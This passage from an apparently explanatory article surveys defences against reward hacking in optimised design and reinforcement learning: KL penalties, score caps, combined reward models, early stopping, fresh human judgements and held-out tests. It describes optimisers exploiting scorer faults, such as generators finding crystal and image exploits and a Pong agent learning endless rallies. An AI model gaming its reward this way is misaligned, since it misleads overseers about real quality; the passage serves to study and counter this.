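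Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the penalty works poorly against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the original generator produces a certain faulty design once in a billion attempts. Producing only that design incurs a penalty of $\beta\ln(10^9)\approx20.7\beta$. If the fault adds 1,000 to the score, the switch raises the score net of the penalty whenever $\beta$ is below about 48. A $\beta$ large enough to prevent this would also suppress ordinary improvements of one or two points.

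Capping the score helps more in such a case. If no design can gain more than 5 points, the switch is worthwhile only when $\beta$ is below about 0.24. The cap in the crystal study removed the incentive for the lithium–oxygen exploit in this way, but the generator then found another exploit.

### Using several scorers

Averaging several scorers reduces the errors they don't share. In the bell-curve example, averaging four scorers with independent errors would raise the quality of the top-scoring of 1,000 designs from 2.3 to 2.9. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would rise to only 2.5, and an unlimited number of such scorers would raise it to only 2.6.

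A more cautious method uses the lowest score, or subtracts a penalty when the scores differ. If one of four scorers mistakenly gives a bracket 500 and the others give it 1, the average is about 126 but the minimum is 1. The method also tends to reject designs that are merely new, as worst-case planning does, because the scorers give them different scores.

In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues tested cautious ways of combining reward models in an experiment based on Gao's. These methods practically eliminated over-optimisation when the program picked the best of many answers, and reduced it in reinforcement learning. The same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the models in a group sometimes made the same mistake.

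Similarly, in the image study, HPS and Grounding DINO together did better overall than either alone, but faulty limbs remained because neither reliably detected them. The crystal benchmark already combines three energy models and requires two to agree, but this does little to exclude cubic magnesium if its energy really is close to the hull.

### Stopping early, asking again and testing

Stopping early limits how far the search can go into the region where the score fails. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping sooner, and gave no better result at the same distance from the original model. In the image study, HPS training was planned for about 3,000 steps, but several measures of picture quality began to collapse soon after step 1,200, so stopping then would have avoided that damage. The MolSkill team, who trained their score on chemists' choices,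 also stopped before its scores became extreme.

As with the chair, the score doesn't show when to stop, so someone has to check real quality during the search. In the table with the faulty scorer, a designer who inspected the winner after 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates would have a fair chance of noticing the fault, which might look like progress from the scores alone.

Fresh human judgements can correct the scorer where the search has found its errors. In 2017 experiments on reinforcement learning from human preferences, Christiano, Leike and colleagues compared collecting judgements throughout training with collecting them all at the start. With early judgements only, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. ArtifactReward similarly used labelled examples of faults that earlier scores had missed.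 The drawback is that people have to give new judgements each time the search moves somewhere new.

A final test that the optimiser had no access to can reveal reward hacking before anyone relies on the design, though it doesn't prevent it. To be useful, the test should have different weaknesses from the score, as a quantum-mechanical calculation does from a neural network that approximates it. The test also should not be used in the search. If a team trains 20 generators and keeps the one with the best test result, it is partly selecting for errors in the test, and it needs new evidence to judge how good that generator is.

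A test can only catch the faults it measures. Density functional theory could reveal an incorrect energy for a lithium–oxygen crystal, but it would probably have confirmed that cubic magnesium was nearly stable. To reject the magnesium, somebody had to look at the list and notice that it contained no new compound.
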